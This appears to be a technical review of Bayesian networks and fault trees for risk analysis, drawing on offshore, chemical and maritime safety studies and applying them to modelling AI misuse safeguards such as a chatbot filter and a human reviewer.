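Suppose a harmful answer has reached a user, and the company wants to know whether the request was disguised. Before the incident, the probability was 0.1. Bayes' rule divides the probability that the request was disguised *and* the harm occurred by the probability of the harm:

P(C | harm) = (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65) / 0.000425 = 0.84.

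Disguised requests make up a tenth of the traffic but account for about five-sixths of the harm. Network software can update the probabilities at any node given any set of observations, which is called conditioning. The observations can include near misses, which are useful because they are more common than actual harm. If the filter misses a harmful answer and the reviewer catches it, the probability that the request was disguised is 0.33. If the company knows only that the filter missed it, that probability is 0.55, and the probability that the reviewer will also miss it rises from 0.2 to 0.425.

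Tolo and Andrews explain how to get 0.84 from a fault tree with C as a repeated event. They first convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which branches on one basic event at a time until it is clear whether the top event occurs. Adding the probabilities of all paths that end in failure gives the probability of the top event. Adding only those compatible with C gives the probability that C and the top event both occur, 0.0003575 here. Dividing by 0.000425 gives 0.84 again.

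Fault-tree programs have also long reported something close to this figure. Portinale equates the probability that a component has failed, given that the system has failed, with a standard measure called Fussell-Vesely importance. As usually defined, the measure counts only the system failures to which the event contributed, so for C it would be 0.838 instead of 0.841. The difference comes from disguised answers that both safeguards missed for unrelated reasons.

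The network's advantage is therefore flexibility. The near miss above would need a fault tree of its own, with a NOT gate for the reviewer's success. With fault trees, an investigator who learns one fact at a time from logs, interviews and the user's account would have to set up a new calculation for each combination. In a network, the investigator enters each fact at a node, and the software updates the probabilities at all the other nodes. The answers are only as good as the inputs, and the 0.84 depends on a figure for C that many companies could give only as an interval.

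### Feedback and time-sliced networks

None of the models so far includes time. A modeller can represent the loop between attack and defence with a time-sliced network, which splits the loop into successive periods. Defence in period 1 affects the attack in period 1, both affect defence in period 2, and so on.

Suppose one attack occurs each period and the defence starts weak. An attack succeeds with probability 0.3 against a weak defence and 0.1 against a strong one. A weak defence becomes strong with probability 0.8 after a successful attack and 0.2 after a failed one, and a strong defence stays strong.

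In period 1 the attack succeeds with probability 0.3. The defence is still weak in period 2 if the attack succeeded and the company did not respond, or if the attack failed and the company made no change anyway:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

The second attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.62 × 0.3 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.224. By period 3, the probability of a weak defence is 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.177.

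These three figures alone do not give the chance of at least one successful attack. Multiplying the three probabilities that no attack succeeds and subtracting the product from 1 gives 0.553, but the right answer is 0.597, because the periods are linked. If no attack has succeeded so far, the company has had little reason to improve its defence, and the network represents this dependence.

An event tree needs 24 endings to represent the same three periods. For 12 periods it would need 49,152, while the network would need 24 nodes, two for each period, and would use the same tables throughout. The modeller has to supply the probabilities at the start, the dependencies within a period, and the dependencies from one period to the next (Montani, Portinale and colleagues, 2005, *DBNet, a tool to convert Dynamic Fault Trees into Dynamic Bayesian Networks*). This is enough as long as the next period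 depends only on the present one.

Fault-tree analysts can handle time with a dynamic fault tree, which also has a gate for one failure that triggers others. The order of failures can matter. If an alarm breaks before the chatbot's filter fails, nobody learns of the problem, but if it breaks an hour after the filter fails, once staff have responded, the broken alarm may do no damage. An ordinary AND gate treats the two cases alike. Analysts usually solve a dynamic tree by listing every state the system can be in, and the list can become enormous. Converting the tree into a time-sliced network avoids this, because each variable's table refers only to the few variables that affect it.

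*Compiling Dynamic Fault Trees into Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Portinale, Bobbio and colleagues, 2007) presents the RADYBAN conversion program as a way for engineers to keep drawing the trees they know. The program still has to make at least one choice that the tree leaves open. If two gates share a component, each implies its own failure probability for it, and the program must combine them. In the paper's example, a trigger disables a spare part with probability 0.8, and the part would fail on its own with probability 0.1. The noisy-OR combines these into 0.82. The older DBNet took the larger of the two, which would be 0.8.

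Longer time steps reduce accuracy, while shorter ones require more computation. Portinale and colleagues tested RADYBAN on a cooling system with spare parts, over 100 hours. With one-hour steps, the program calculated a 0.03109 probability of failure by the end, compared with 0.03127 from two programs that treat time as continuous. Three-minute steps gave 0.03125 but required 2,000 steps instead of 100. The error from one-hour steps was larger early on, at about 7% after ten hours. The choice of step would matter more for AI misuse, because a one-month step hides any attack and response that both happen within a week.

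A time-sliced network can also reason backwards, and here the published example seems to be wrong. Portinale and colleagues suppose that someone saw the cooling system working at 20 hours and found it failed at 60. They report a probability of about 0.4% that it had already failed at 50 hours, and conclude that something very unlikely must have happened in the last ten. But their own table puts the probability of failure at 0.000312 by 20 hours, 0.004575 by 50 and 0.007679 by 60. If nothing is repaired, the probability that the system had failed by 50 hours is

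(0.004575 − 0.000312) / (0.007679 − 0.000312) ≈ 0.58.

The 0.4% is close to the result of ignoring the observation at 60 hours. The forecasts agreed with those of other programs to several decimal places, so the error probably lies in how the program or its users handled that last observation. A fault tree would not have produced such a figure, and anyone who gets one from a network should check it by hand where possible.

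Some loops remain awkward to model even after unrolling. Portinale lists continuous variables and continuous time among the open problems, and the price of stolen model access, which buyers and sellers move all day, does not divide naturally into periods. Wilson and colleagues describe flowgraphs as an alternative for some of these cases. A flowgraph's nodes are states of the whole system, such as "one pump failed", so an arrow can lead back to an earlier state when someone repairs the pump. Each arrow has its own distribution of waiting times. But the number of states grows quickly as the system gets larger. Tolo and Andrews would use this kind of model only for the few components that need it and pass the resulting joint probabilities to an ordinary tree.

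Strategic behaviour is harder still to represent. In the three-period example, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.3 or 0.1 regardless of what it expects the company to do next. A real attacker who knows that a successful attack will prompt a stronger defence might save the best method for the most valuable target, or stay quiet after getting in so that the company never learns of it. The company might also strengthen its defence before any attack because it expects one. Adding more periods will not capture this, because each side's probabilities depend on what it believes the other will do. The modeller would have to use game theory to work out both sides' choices together, then put the results into the network's tables.

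## What happened when offshore, chemical and maritime safety adopted Bayesian networks?

Engineers in the offshore, chemical and maritime industries already used fault trees and event trees for their equipment. From the early 2000s, researchers added Bayesian networks, mainly to include causes such as training, time pressure and management. They have published many worked examples, but there is much less evidence that operators used the networks to run a platform or a ship, or that anyone compared the predictions with later accidents.

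### Trees for hardware, networks for people

The Norwegian offshore industry had a clear reason to look beyond equipment in its risk analysis. *Activity-based risk analysis for process plant operations* (Haugen, Edwin and colleagues, 2016) links more than half of Norwegian gas leaks to human intervention, but the standard analysis counts only equipment. Because leaks can cause fires and explosions, that analysis misses much of the risk.

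An early attempt to include them was BORA, a Norwegian project on barriers and operational risk that ran from 2004 to 2006. ConocoPhillips Norge and Statoil contributed to its two case studies, according to the project's *Operational risk analysis* report. BORA kept the trees and adjusted the probabilities of their basic events to suit the platform. Analysts graded each influence, such as time pressure or a technician's experience, from *a* (better than the industry's reference level) to *f* (unacceptable). By default, an influence graded *f* multiplies the typical failure probability by 10, one graded *c* leaves it unchanged, and one graded *a* divides it by 10. If two equally weighted influences are graded *f* and *c*, the multiplier is 5.5, and a failure probability of 0.1% becomes 0.55%. *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (BORA-Release)* (Sklet, Vinnem and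 Aven, 2006) applies the method to a platform and proposes using it to estimate how far a safety measure would reduce leaks.

Hybrid causal logic puts a Bayesian network underneath the trees. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, from the University of Maryland, describes three layers: a diagram of the accident sequence, fault trees showing why each barrier might fail, and a network of the human and organisational causes. The method's developers worked mainly on aviation. Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009) adapted it to oil and gas in *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method in offshore risk analysis*, using an example from BORA.

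In that example, a crew inspects a pipe and, when reassembling it, fits a flange (the joint between two sections) incorrectly. The technician's own check, a check by someone else or a leak test may catch the mistake before oil and gas flow again. Each of these barriers has a fault tree with three basic events: the work programme doesn't call for the check, the crew skips it, or they carry it out and miss the fault. The network beneath the fault trees contains influences such as time pressure, training and the layout of the flanges, some of which affect several basic events.

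These shared influences make the calculation harder. A rushed job can defeat several checks at once, as disguised requests did with the chatbot's safeguards. An analyst who solves the network first and then enters separate probabilities into an ordinary fault-tree program loses that link and underestimates the risk. Røed and colleagues therefore recommend software that solves both layers together, such as a program written for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Converting the trees into network nodes would also give the right answer, but engineers would lose the diagrams they know.

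The other difficulty is the number of probabilities. One node in the example, for how well the crew carries out the leak test, has six possible grades and four parents with six grades each. Its table needs 6⁵ = 7,776 entries. Røed and colleagues fill it by assuming that a node's grade will probably be close to its parents' grades. For each possible grade j, they calculate a weighted distance from the parents,

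Zⱼ = Σ wᵢ × (number of grades between j and parent i's grade),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and turn it into a probability:

P(j) = e^(−R·Zⱼ) / Σₖ e^(−R·Zₖ).

Besides the weights, the experts estimate how many times more likely an excellent leak test is than an average one when all four parents are excellent. This ratio fixes R. In the example it is 20, and excellent and average are two grades apart, so e^(2R) = 20 and R is about 1.5. The experts therefore supply five numbers instead of 7,776. When all four parents are excellent, the leak test is excellent with probability 0.78 and unacceptable with probability 0.0004.

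The formula treats unexpectedly good and bad results alike, so it also gives a probability of 0.0004 that the test is excellent when all four parents are unacceptable. Røed and colleagues acknowledge that most experts would give this a lower probability than the opposite case, and suggest a more complicated version of the formula that allows for the difference. They didn't calculate the probability of a leak, so the example shows how to build such a model but not whether it would change a platform's estimated risk.

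Later Norwegian work continued to focus on human causes. *Risk modelling of maintenance work on major process equipment on offshore petroleum installations* (Vinnem, Bye and colleagues, 2012) presented Risk_OMT, which extends the BORA model. *On the development of failure models for hydrocarbon leaks during maintenance work* (Vinnem, 2013) drew on 70 past cases, a firmer basis than expert opinion alone.

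### What the networks changed

*Safety analysis in process facilities* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2011) compared a fault tree with a Bayesian network converted from it, using a chemical plant system that feeds propane into a gas-cleaning column. An automatic valve controls the pressure, and an operator can close a manual valve if the automatic one fails. Both methods gave a probability of 0.272 that the whole system fails. Given such a failure, the probability that the operator was at fault rose from 0.27 to 0.73.

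Khakzad and colleagues then added an alarm with three states to the network. The alarm can sound when it should, sound when it should not, or stay silent. The probability of system failure fell to about 0.115. Given a failure, the probability of an operator error was now only 0.13, and the most likely cause on the manual side was a mechanical fault in the valve, at 0.89. A plant manager would now spend money on valve maintenance before operator training.

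But the lower risk comes from the new inputs and not from the use of a network. In the first model, the operator fails 27% of the time when needed. In the second, the published figures imply about 2%, because the alarm stays silent in roughly 1% of valve failures and the operator ignores about 1% of genuine alarms. A fault tree with 0.02 for the operator gives the same result:

0.7326 × [1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.1393)] ≈ 0.115,

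where 0.7326 is the probability that automatic control fails and 0.1393 the probability that the manual valve is faulty. The paper reports an overall operator failure rate of 0.27 in both models, which hides the change. In the second model, that rate mostly consists of times when the alarm was rightly silent and the operator had nothing to do. Khakzad and colleagues offered the case as an illustration and did not compare it with accident records. Their later study of the solvent tank used invented ones.

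In drilling, a Bayesian network might have changed a manager's priorities. Bolsover and Falck's *Real-time risk assessment and decision support using Bayesian networks* describes SOUL, a demonstration tool from the risk-management company DNV GL that estimates the probability of a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas, while a rig drills one well. The network covers equipment, the competence of key staff and the results of management audits. The arrows run from competence to audit results because a poor audit is a sign of poor competence, not a cause of it.

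In one scenario, a rig manager learns that an inexperienced engineer has taken over the drilling mud, the heavy fluid whose weight holds back the pressure in the well. Entering this into the tool raises the probability of a blowout by only about 2%, because the blowout preventer (the equipment that seals the well in an emergency) is still working. Poor audit results for recruitment, contractor management and training then raise it much more, because they cast doubt on many of the crew. When part of the blowout preventer fails a test, the probability rises sharply again and exceeds the tool's tolerable limit.

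A manager using SOUL would therefore worry less about the new engineer than about the system that hired him. That correction is useful if the network is right, but it depends on probabilities the developers entered. The scenario is hypothetical, and Bolsover and Falck report no comparison with real blowouts. In *Bayesian network modelling of an offshore electrical generation system*, Loughney and Wang similarly used expert judgement to fill gaps in their model's data.

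Trucco, Cagno and colleagues (2008), in *A Bayesian Belief Network modelling of organisational factors in risk analysis*, studied collisions involving high-speed ships. They linked 64 basic events (38 human errors and 26 technical failures) from an EU-funded project's fault tree for open-water collisions to a Bayesian network. The network covers the ship's operator, the shipyard, the port, the regulators and the surrounding conditions. Six maritime risk experts supplied its probabilities over several rounds of questioning.

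Trucco and colleagues used Bayes' rule to connect the network to the tree:

P(error | conditions) = P(conditions | error) × P(error) / P(conditions).

The probability of the error comes from past data or an existing model, and the network supplies the probability of the conditions. The experts only estimate how often each combination of conditions is present when the error occurs. For a mistake by the helmsman, they estimated that 5% of cases occur with a knowledgeable crew, a correct position and a working GPS, and 25% with the opposite of all three. If ships met that worst combination 5% of the time (an invented figure), the mistake would be five times as likely under it as on average. Trucco and colleagues argue that experts find this easier than estimating the error's probability from scratch. However, the method relies on experts remembering fairly, and people who investigate an accident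 may notice bad conditions that they would have overlooked on an uneventful voyage.

The team then varied the quality of the crew and the ship's compliance with international rules, in conditions typical of the Mediterranean and of the North Sea. They reported that crew quality affected the probability of a collision about ten times as much as compliance did, and even more in the rougher North Sea. A shipping company could take this as a reason to spend first on selecting and training its crews.

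The ranking partly reflects the team's decision to link crew performance to all 25 of the tree's critical events. They also claim that their method needs no extra calculation for events that share a cause, which seems to conflict with the warning from Røed and colleagues. Even when a crew's general quality is known, its performance on a given night is uncertain, and a bad night makes several errors more likely at once. Trucco and colleagues did not test the model against later collisions, although they suggest that incident databases could be used to update it.

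### What operators used

Companies took part in some of this research. *Evaluation of the Risk OMT model for maintenance work on major offshore process equipment* (Gran, Bye and colleagues, 2012) lists Equinor, the oil company formerly called Statoil, among its affiliations. Taking part in a study is weaker evidence of adoption than using a model to make decisions.

For routine work, Norwegian operators had a much simpler model called PLOFAM, which estimates how often leaks will occur. The industry association Offshore Norge has published its documentation and expected Equinor, ConocoPhillips and Lundin to use the model in most of their risk analyses. PLOFAM relies on the number of pieces of equipment of each type, because that was the best single predictor of past leaks. Two platforms with the same equipment therefore get the same estimate, even if one has a tired and badly trained crew.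 According to the documentation, the model leaves out many other influences, and leak rates differ considerably between installations.

Bolsover and Falck, who had reason to promote networks, wrote that the oil and gas industry had not widely adopted them for major accidents. They name some obstacles, all of which they consider manageable. Building a network takes a lot of experts' time, many engineers are unused to Bayesian reasoning, and the network calculates only probabilities, so estimating the size of a fire or the number of deaths requires a separate model. Røed and colleagues likewise call their own method resource-intensive.

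More recent evidence is limited. *Advances in Health, Safety, and Environment System Management Models in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2026) reviews work published between 2020 and 2025 and calls the operational adoption of newer hybrid models unclear. Bayesian networks accounted for one of the 17 studies in its sample, and nearly two-thirds of the sample came from Iran, so it is too small and lopsided to measure how common the networks are. Researchers are still interested in them, though. Kashfin, Larif and colleagues, reviewing work from 2015 to 2025 on dismantling offshore installations, list Bayesian networks as one of three main approaches to modelling the risk.

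### The dispute over validation

Only six experts supplied the probabilities for the whole maritime network, and a different six might have ranked crews and compliance differently. None of the studies of the propane system, the flange, the drilling rig and the high-speed ships compared predicted accidents with later ones. A plausible ranking of causes is also weak evidence that a network is accurate, because experts who already believe that crews matter will tend to produce a network in which crews matter.

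Røed and colleagues reply that there are no true probabilities to check against, because the numbers express the analysts' uncertainty. They say every risk analysis has this problem, including one that uses only fault trees, and that people should judge how the numbers were produced. For that reason they want broad groups of experts to supply the numbers. Hänninen (2014), in *Bayesian networks for maritime traffic accident prevention*, makes a related case for using networks in maritime safety. Accident data there are scarce and of uneven quality, and a network can represent relationships that are uncertain and not necessarily causal.

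Nobody can look up the true probability of a blowout on one well, as the reply says, but subjective probabilities can still be tested over many cases. If a model gives each of 1,000 leak tests a 1% chance of failure and 80 fail, something is wrong with the model. The top event is hard to check because of the same scarcity of data that makes networks attractive. If the probability of a blowout were one in 1,000 per well, the chance of seeing none would fall to 5% only after about 3,000 wells. Nodes lower in the network need far fewer observations. If a crew deliberately loosened flanges before 300 leak tests and the tests caught every one, a claimed miss rate of 1% would look too high by the same 5% standard. Validation could therefore start with the barriers, long before there are enough accidents to test the overall blowout probability.

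Another criticism applies to both trees and networks. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, argues that some accidents arise from how an entire system behaves, and that chains of causes and events cannot describe them. Røed and colleagues accept that no method covers everything, but they point out that causal models have worked in many industries and that networks improve them. The two views may be compatible, since *Probabilistic risk assessment for inert gas system on oil tanker ships* (2026) combines a network with STAMP, an alternative proposed by critics of causal chains. The combination may help analysts find causes that a tree would leave out, but the resulting probabilities still need checking.

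### Which of these conditions hold for AI

An AI company's chatbot filter and human reviewer resemble the two checks on an offshore flange, one by the technician and one by a second person. A rushed product launch could weaken both safeguards, much as time pressure does on a platform. The usual compromise of combining a tree with a network therefore carries over quite well. The tree can show the order of the safeguards, and the network underneath can add deadlines, staffing and training.

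Failure data for individual safeguards may even be easier to collect for AI than for offshore platforms. A company can test its filter on thousands of harmful answers without endangering anyone, while loosening 300 flanges on a working platform would be slow and possibly dangerous. The tests are only informative if the answers resemble those the filter will process in use.

For *Analysis of HC leaks in 2010–2011*, Vinnem and Røed (2012) could use investigation reports from all the relevant companies that had hydrocarbon leaks on the Norwegian shelf between 2008 and 2011. An AI company with only its own records would have much less incident data, especially on rare and serious harms. Offshore equipment also changes slowly, so flange counts help predict the next year's leaks. But a new version of an AI model can fail in different ways from the last one, so older failure rates may no longer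 apply.

Unlike the pressure in an oil well, a person trying to misuse an AI system looks for the weakest barrier. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic can therefore be far too low once attackers have found a method that works. BORA and the maritime study also start with a typical failure probability and adjust it for local conditions. Nobody has a typical probability for a harm that has never happened, such as the loss of control over an advanced model. A network might still help a company judge which conditions make such a harm more likely, but the starting probability would have to come from somewhere else.

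## How are very large networks built and kept manageable?

A large Bayesian network can need thousands of probabilities, and for most AI risks people would have to supply nearly all of them from judgement. HEPAR, a network for diagnosing liver disease, needed more than 3,700, according to *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (2000), which describes software for finding a single entry in a table too big for the screen. In the early 1990s a network of 109 nodes counted as large. By 1996, Mahoney and Laskey expected finished systems to have thousands of variables (*Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*).

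### Shortening the tables

The number of parents per node matters more than the number of nodes. The noisy-OR rule cuts the 1,024 rows for ten yes-or-no parents to 11 numbers, but tables grow faster still when the nodes have graded states. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (1994), in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, give the general formula:

numbers needed = (s − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ,

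where s is the number of states of the node and s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of its parents. The 1 comes off because the probabilities in a row must add up to 1. A three-state node with four three-state parents therefore needs 2 × 3⁴ = 162 numbers, and a fifth such parent would raise this to 486.

Pradhan and colleagues built a medical network of 448 nodes and 908 arrows, in which a disease can be absent, mild, moderate or severe. They used the noisy-MAX, a version of the noisy-OR for graded states. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the node takes the highest level. By their count, this rule needs 24 numbers, compared with 162 for the full table. To see how the rule works, suppose each of two causes alone leads to no harm with probability 0.5, moderate harm with probability 0.4 and severe harm with probability 0.1. With both present, the chance of no harm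 is 0.5² = 0.25 and the chance of at most moderate harm is 0.9² = 0.81, so severe harm has probability 0.19.

The noisy-MAX assumes that the effects of separate causes never add up to a more severe one. If neither of two causes could produce severe harm alone, it gives severe harm a probability of zero when both are present, although two moderate weaknesses in a company's security could well add up to a severe breach. AI risk modellers also lack an equivalent of the older medical knowledge base that the team used, which had taken two years to develop. The team took the strengths of the links from its frequency scores, but still had to assess about 560 probabilities themselves.

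Ranked nodes suit variables whose causes can offset one another. In *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, Fenton, Neil and Caballero (2007) divide a scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each grade of a variable. A weighted average of the parents' positions on the scale gives the centre of a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1. The probability of each grade is the share of the area under the curve that lies within its interval. Four weights and the width of the curve are enough to fill the table of 162 numbers.

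Suppose a reviewer's performance depends on training (weight 0.4), time per answer (0.3), tools (0.2) and staffing (0.1). Training is high, time is low, and the other two are medium. Using the midpoint of each interval (the full method averages over several points), the centre is

0.4 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.53.

With a standard deviation of 0.2, performance is low with probability 0.157, medium with 0.597 and high with 0.246. The averaging assumes that good training makes up for lack of time at a fixed rate, which cannot hold for a reviewer who has two seconds per answer. The method offers other formulas for such cases, including one that gives more weight to the weakest parent. The method also normally uses the same standard deviation in every row, although experts are usually less sure about unusual combinations than about familiar ones.

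The weighted-sum algorithm, from *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, averages whole distributions instead of the positions that ranked nodes use. In its example, a node has three parents with five grades each. Instead of all 125 combinations, the expert describes five cases in which the parents' grades fit together, and the algorithm mixes those five distributions according to the parents' weights. The two methods can give very different results. If one parent is excellent and an equally important one is terrible, ranked nodes with an ordinary average predict a middling result, while the weighted sum may predict a result that is either very good or very bad. An analyst should ask the expert which is more realistic before choosing a method. Researchers are still comparing the two, as *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*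 (2026) does in a software company's research organisation.

Intermediate nodes shorten a probability table without any formula. If ten yes-or-no parents form two groups of five, and each group feeds one yes-or-no summary node, the network needs 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 numbers instead of 1,024. The analyst must assume that each summary keeps everything about its group that affects the child node. Suppose coded wording and misspellings feed a node for "difficult wording", while rare languages and great length feed one for "unfamiliar format". Coded wording in a rare language might get past the chatbot's filter 95% of the time, but it shares a row with misspelt words in a very long answer, so the table gives both the same probability.

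An analyst can also delete a parent that makes little difference, which halves the table if the parent has two states. But a link that is weak on average can be strong in a rare case. Kjærulff (1994), in *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences*, scores links by conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average, given the variables around them. In his tests he removed links until their scores added up to 0.001. Suppose a secret phrase switches off the chatbot's filter. The phrase appears in one request in 10,000, and the filter otherwise misses 1% of harmful answers. The link from phrase to filter scores only 0.00046, so it would qualify for removal even though it matters most to an attacker. His limit of 0.001 guarantees only that no probability in the affected part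 of the network moves by more than about 0.02, which is some 50 times the probability of the chatbot's top event. Once an analyst enters new evidence, the guarantee becomes a rough guide.

Pradhan and colleagues' software deleted causes more carefully. When an analyst wanted to see only part of the network, it raised the leak probabilities to make up for the causes it left out. In the chatbot's network, disguised requests make up a tenth of the traffic and defeat the filter with probability 0.526. Folding them into the filter's leak of 0.05 gives

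1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.526) = 0.1,

which is the filter's correct average miss rate. The same step gives the reviewer's correct rate of 0.2. But the shared cause has gone, so the network now puts the chance that both miss an answer at 0.02 instead of 0.0425. Folding is therefore safe for a cause that affects only one of the remaining nodes, and unsafe for a common cause.

### Reusable fragments

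Large networks often repeat the same structure. If a modeller copies and pastes a fragment, any later correction has to be made in every copy. *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks* (Koller and Pfeffer, 1997) addresses this by borrowing the idea of classes from programming. A class is a network fragment with input, output and hidden nodes. Each use of the class is an instance, and all instances share the class's probability tables. In the paper's example, a road accident involves a driver, a car, a road and the weather, and the car contains an engine, brakes, steering and tyres, each with its own class. A modeller can define a sports car as a subclass, which keeps the ordinary car's tables except where the modeller replaces them.

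In the chatbot's network, the filter could be such a fragment. Its input is whether the request is disguised, its output is whether the filter misses the answer, and its hidden nodes might include the filter's score for how harmful the answer looks. An analyst who knows the input and the output learns nothing more about the reviewer from that score, because every route between a hidden node and the outside must cross the fragment's boundary along an arrow. That arrow starts at an input node if it leads in and at an output node if it leads out. The analyst already knows that node's value, which blocks the route.

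Because of this separation, one team can redesign the inside of the filter while another works on the reviewer, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their meaning. The software can also replace a whole fragment with a single table linking its inputs to its outputs, and restore the detail when someone needs it. But the proof covers only the dependencies shown in the diagram. If one contractor labelled the filter's training data and also trained the reviewers, the diagram omits a real dependency between the two fragments until the modeller adds the contractor as an input to both.

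Reusing a class can substantially reduce the number of probabilities a network needs. In a model of a ten-step cyberattack, for example, whether each step succeeds might depend on the attacker's skill and the target's defences, both graded low, medium or high. Each step then needs nine probabilities, one for each combination of skill and defences, so ten separate steps need 90. If five of the steps are instances of one class, they share nine probabilities and the other five steps need 45, for a total of 54.

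An error in the class is repeated in all five steps. Suppose the class gives a highly skilled attacker a 0.8 chance of success per step against weak defences, when the right figure is 0.9. The chance of getting through all five steps comes out as 0.8⁵ = 0.33 instead of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Five separate estimates could each be as far off, but some would probably be too high and others too low. In proportional terms, five independent errors typically combine to about √5, or 2.2, times a single error, while five copies of the same error combine to five times. However, a reviewer has one table to check instead of five. If one step is harder than the others in a single row, a subclass can replace that row, which adds one number to the model.

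When five steps share a probability table, software that samples uncertain values should draw one value and use it for all five. Suppose the chance of passing each step seems equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9. The chance of passing all five is then either 0.33 or 0.59. Drawing a separate value for each step would mostly give results in between, which would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

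Koller and Pfeffer acknowledge two limitations that matter for modelling AI risk. Their language fixes the number of objects in advance, so it cannot represent uncertainty about how many attackers there are. It is also poorly suited to objects that influence one another over time, such as an attacker and a defender, because the natural approach of giving each its own object would create a cycle. Combining them into one object avoids the cycle but loses the separation between them.

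### The cost of calculation

A computer may be unable to work with a network even if its tables are short. The standard exact method rearranges the network into a junction tree, a tree of overlapping clusters of variables. The software first links any two parents that share a child and drops the arrowheads. It then adds links until every loop of four or more nodes has a link across it. Nodes that are all linked to one another form a cluster if no other node is linked to all of them.

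The chatbot's network has two clusters. One holds disguise, filter and reviewer, and the other holds model, filter, reviewer and harm. When the analyst records that harm occurred, the software updates the second cluster and reduces it to a table for the shared variables, filter and reviewer. It uses this table to update the first cluster, where the probability of disguise rises from 0.1 to 0.84. In a larger tree of clusters, one sweep of such updates towards a chosen cluster and one sweep back are enough to update every variable.

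Each cluster needs an entry for every combination of its variables' states. The chatbot's clusters have 8 and 16 entries, but a cluster of 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million, and one of 30 has about a billion. The size of the largest cluster therefore mostly determines how much computation is needed. A chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, needs fewer than 4,000 entries in total, while a single node with 20 yes-or-no parents needs more than two million.

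The noisy-OR doesn't solve this problem on its own, because a node and all its parents still end up in one cluster. *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (1999) presents a way to split the rule into smaller pieces. This made exact calculation workable on the 448-node medical network and another large one, where no earlier exact method had performed well. Koller and Pfeffer show that, with fragments, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of objects, provided that each object's own clusters stay small. The software can also reuse some calculations for instances of the same class.

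For AI misuse, cluster size can depend on how the modeller represents correlated abilities. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Linking every pair of the ten attack steps would put them all in one cluster, with 1,024 combinations before counting any other variable. A shared parent with three grades for the AI model's ability would raise each step's table from nine numbers to 27 but leave the steps in separate clusters. Jackson and colleagues warn that such additions introduce new uncertain numbers, which can defeat the purpose of adding them.

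Removing weak links may help when exact calculation takes too much memory. One of Kjærulff's test networks, for diagnosing nerve disorders, had about 190 nodes and needed 183.5 million table entries. Removing 190 links cut this to 7.3 million, few enough for exact calculation. Part of that saving arose because the test had already fixed some variables at their normal values, and the saving on a network for lymph node disease was only 36%. Zheng and colleagues keep the links and compress the tables by storing runs of repeated entries once. They treat each group of dependent components as one node with many states, and applied the method to a satellite's attitude control system.

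Sampling replaces exact calculation when the clusters are still too large. In the simplest version, the software draws a value for each node without parents, then draws each child's value from the table row that matches its parents' values, and so on down the network. It repeats this thousands of times and counts the outcomes. The work per run grows with the number of nodes instead of the size of the clusters. Kjærulff used 10,000 such runs to judge which links to remove from the nerve network, because its exact tables were too large.

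Sampling needs many runs when the harm is rare. The chatbot's top event has a probability of 0.000425, so 10,000 runs would produce about four cases of harm, and the estimate could easily be wrong by half. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 100 cases, or about 235,000 runs. For a harm with a probability of one in a million, the same precision would take about 100 million runs.

Gibbs sampling, an alternative to exact calculation, starts with a value for every variable and redraws one variable at a time. It can get stuck on a network converted from a fault tree. If an AND gate's output is "no" and one of its two inputs has occurred, the sampler cannot switch on the other input until the output changes, and it cannot change the output until both inputs have occurred. Exact calculation is therefore worth some effort for risk networks, even if it requires a simpler design.

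### Could AI risk models share parts?

Groups modelling AI risk could save work by sharing parts of their networks. Jackson and colleagues suggest sharing common subgraphs, lists of attacker steps and recurring risk factors. For cyberattacks, they consider MITRE ATT&CK a good starting point. This public catalogue lists attackers' tactics and techniques, which the MITRE Corporation compiles from real attacks. They find no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

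Even for cyberattacks, ATT&CK would only supply names for the parts. A reusable fragment also needs agreed inputs and outputs, a definition of each grade and a table of probabilities. Two groups that both include a step called "phishing" cannot exchange fragments if one means a single email and the other means a month-long campaign. Someone also has to update the tables as AI systems improve. Participants in the workshop behind the paper thought risk modelling already had too few resources to keep up.

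The other risks would be harder to catalogue. A detailed public list of the steps towards a biological weapon could help someone build one, so a library might have to publish the structure and restrict the details to trusted bodies. Jackson and colleagues report support for such tiered disclosure. Loss of control has far fewer past cases to draw on than cybercrime. The influence diagrams of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) have modules that other groups could in principle borrow, but the modules rest largely on argument and judgement.

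A library could also encourage modellers to build networks larger than their evidence supports. Workshop participants doubted that extra complexity was justified with the data now available, because fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Mahoney and Laskey advised building a rough working version of a large network early, with "stubs" in place of unfinished modules. For AI risk, some stubs should probably stay as single nodes until there is evidence to justify modelling them in more detail.

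Sharing fragments conflicts with another of the workshop's ideas, which was to build several models of the same risk and trust the results more where they agree. If three groups use the same table for phishing, their agreement about phishing is no longer independent evidence. The groups could share names and definitions so that others can compare their results, but estimate the most important tables separately.

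## Can a network be learned from accident and incident records?

Software can learn both the probabilities and the arrows of a Bayesian network from records, so experts would not have to estimate thousands of numbers by judgement. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) describes methods for both, including ways to handle incomplete records. These methods need records that fairly represent what the network models. Accident databases contain only the occasions when something went wrong, and public databases of AI incidents contain only those that somebody noticed and reported, so even a sound method can produce a badly misleading network from them.

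### Learning the probabilities

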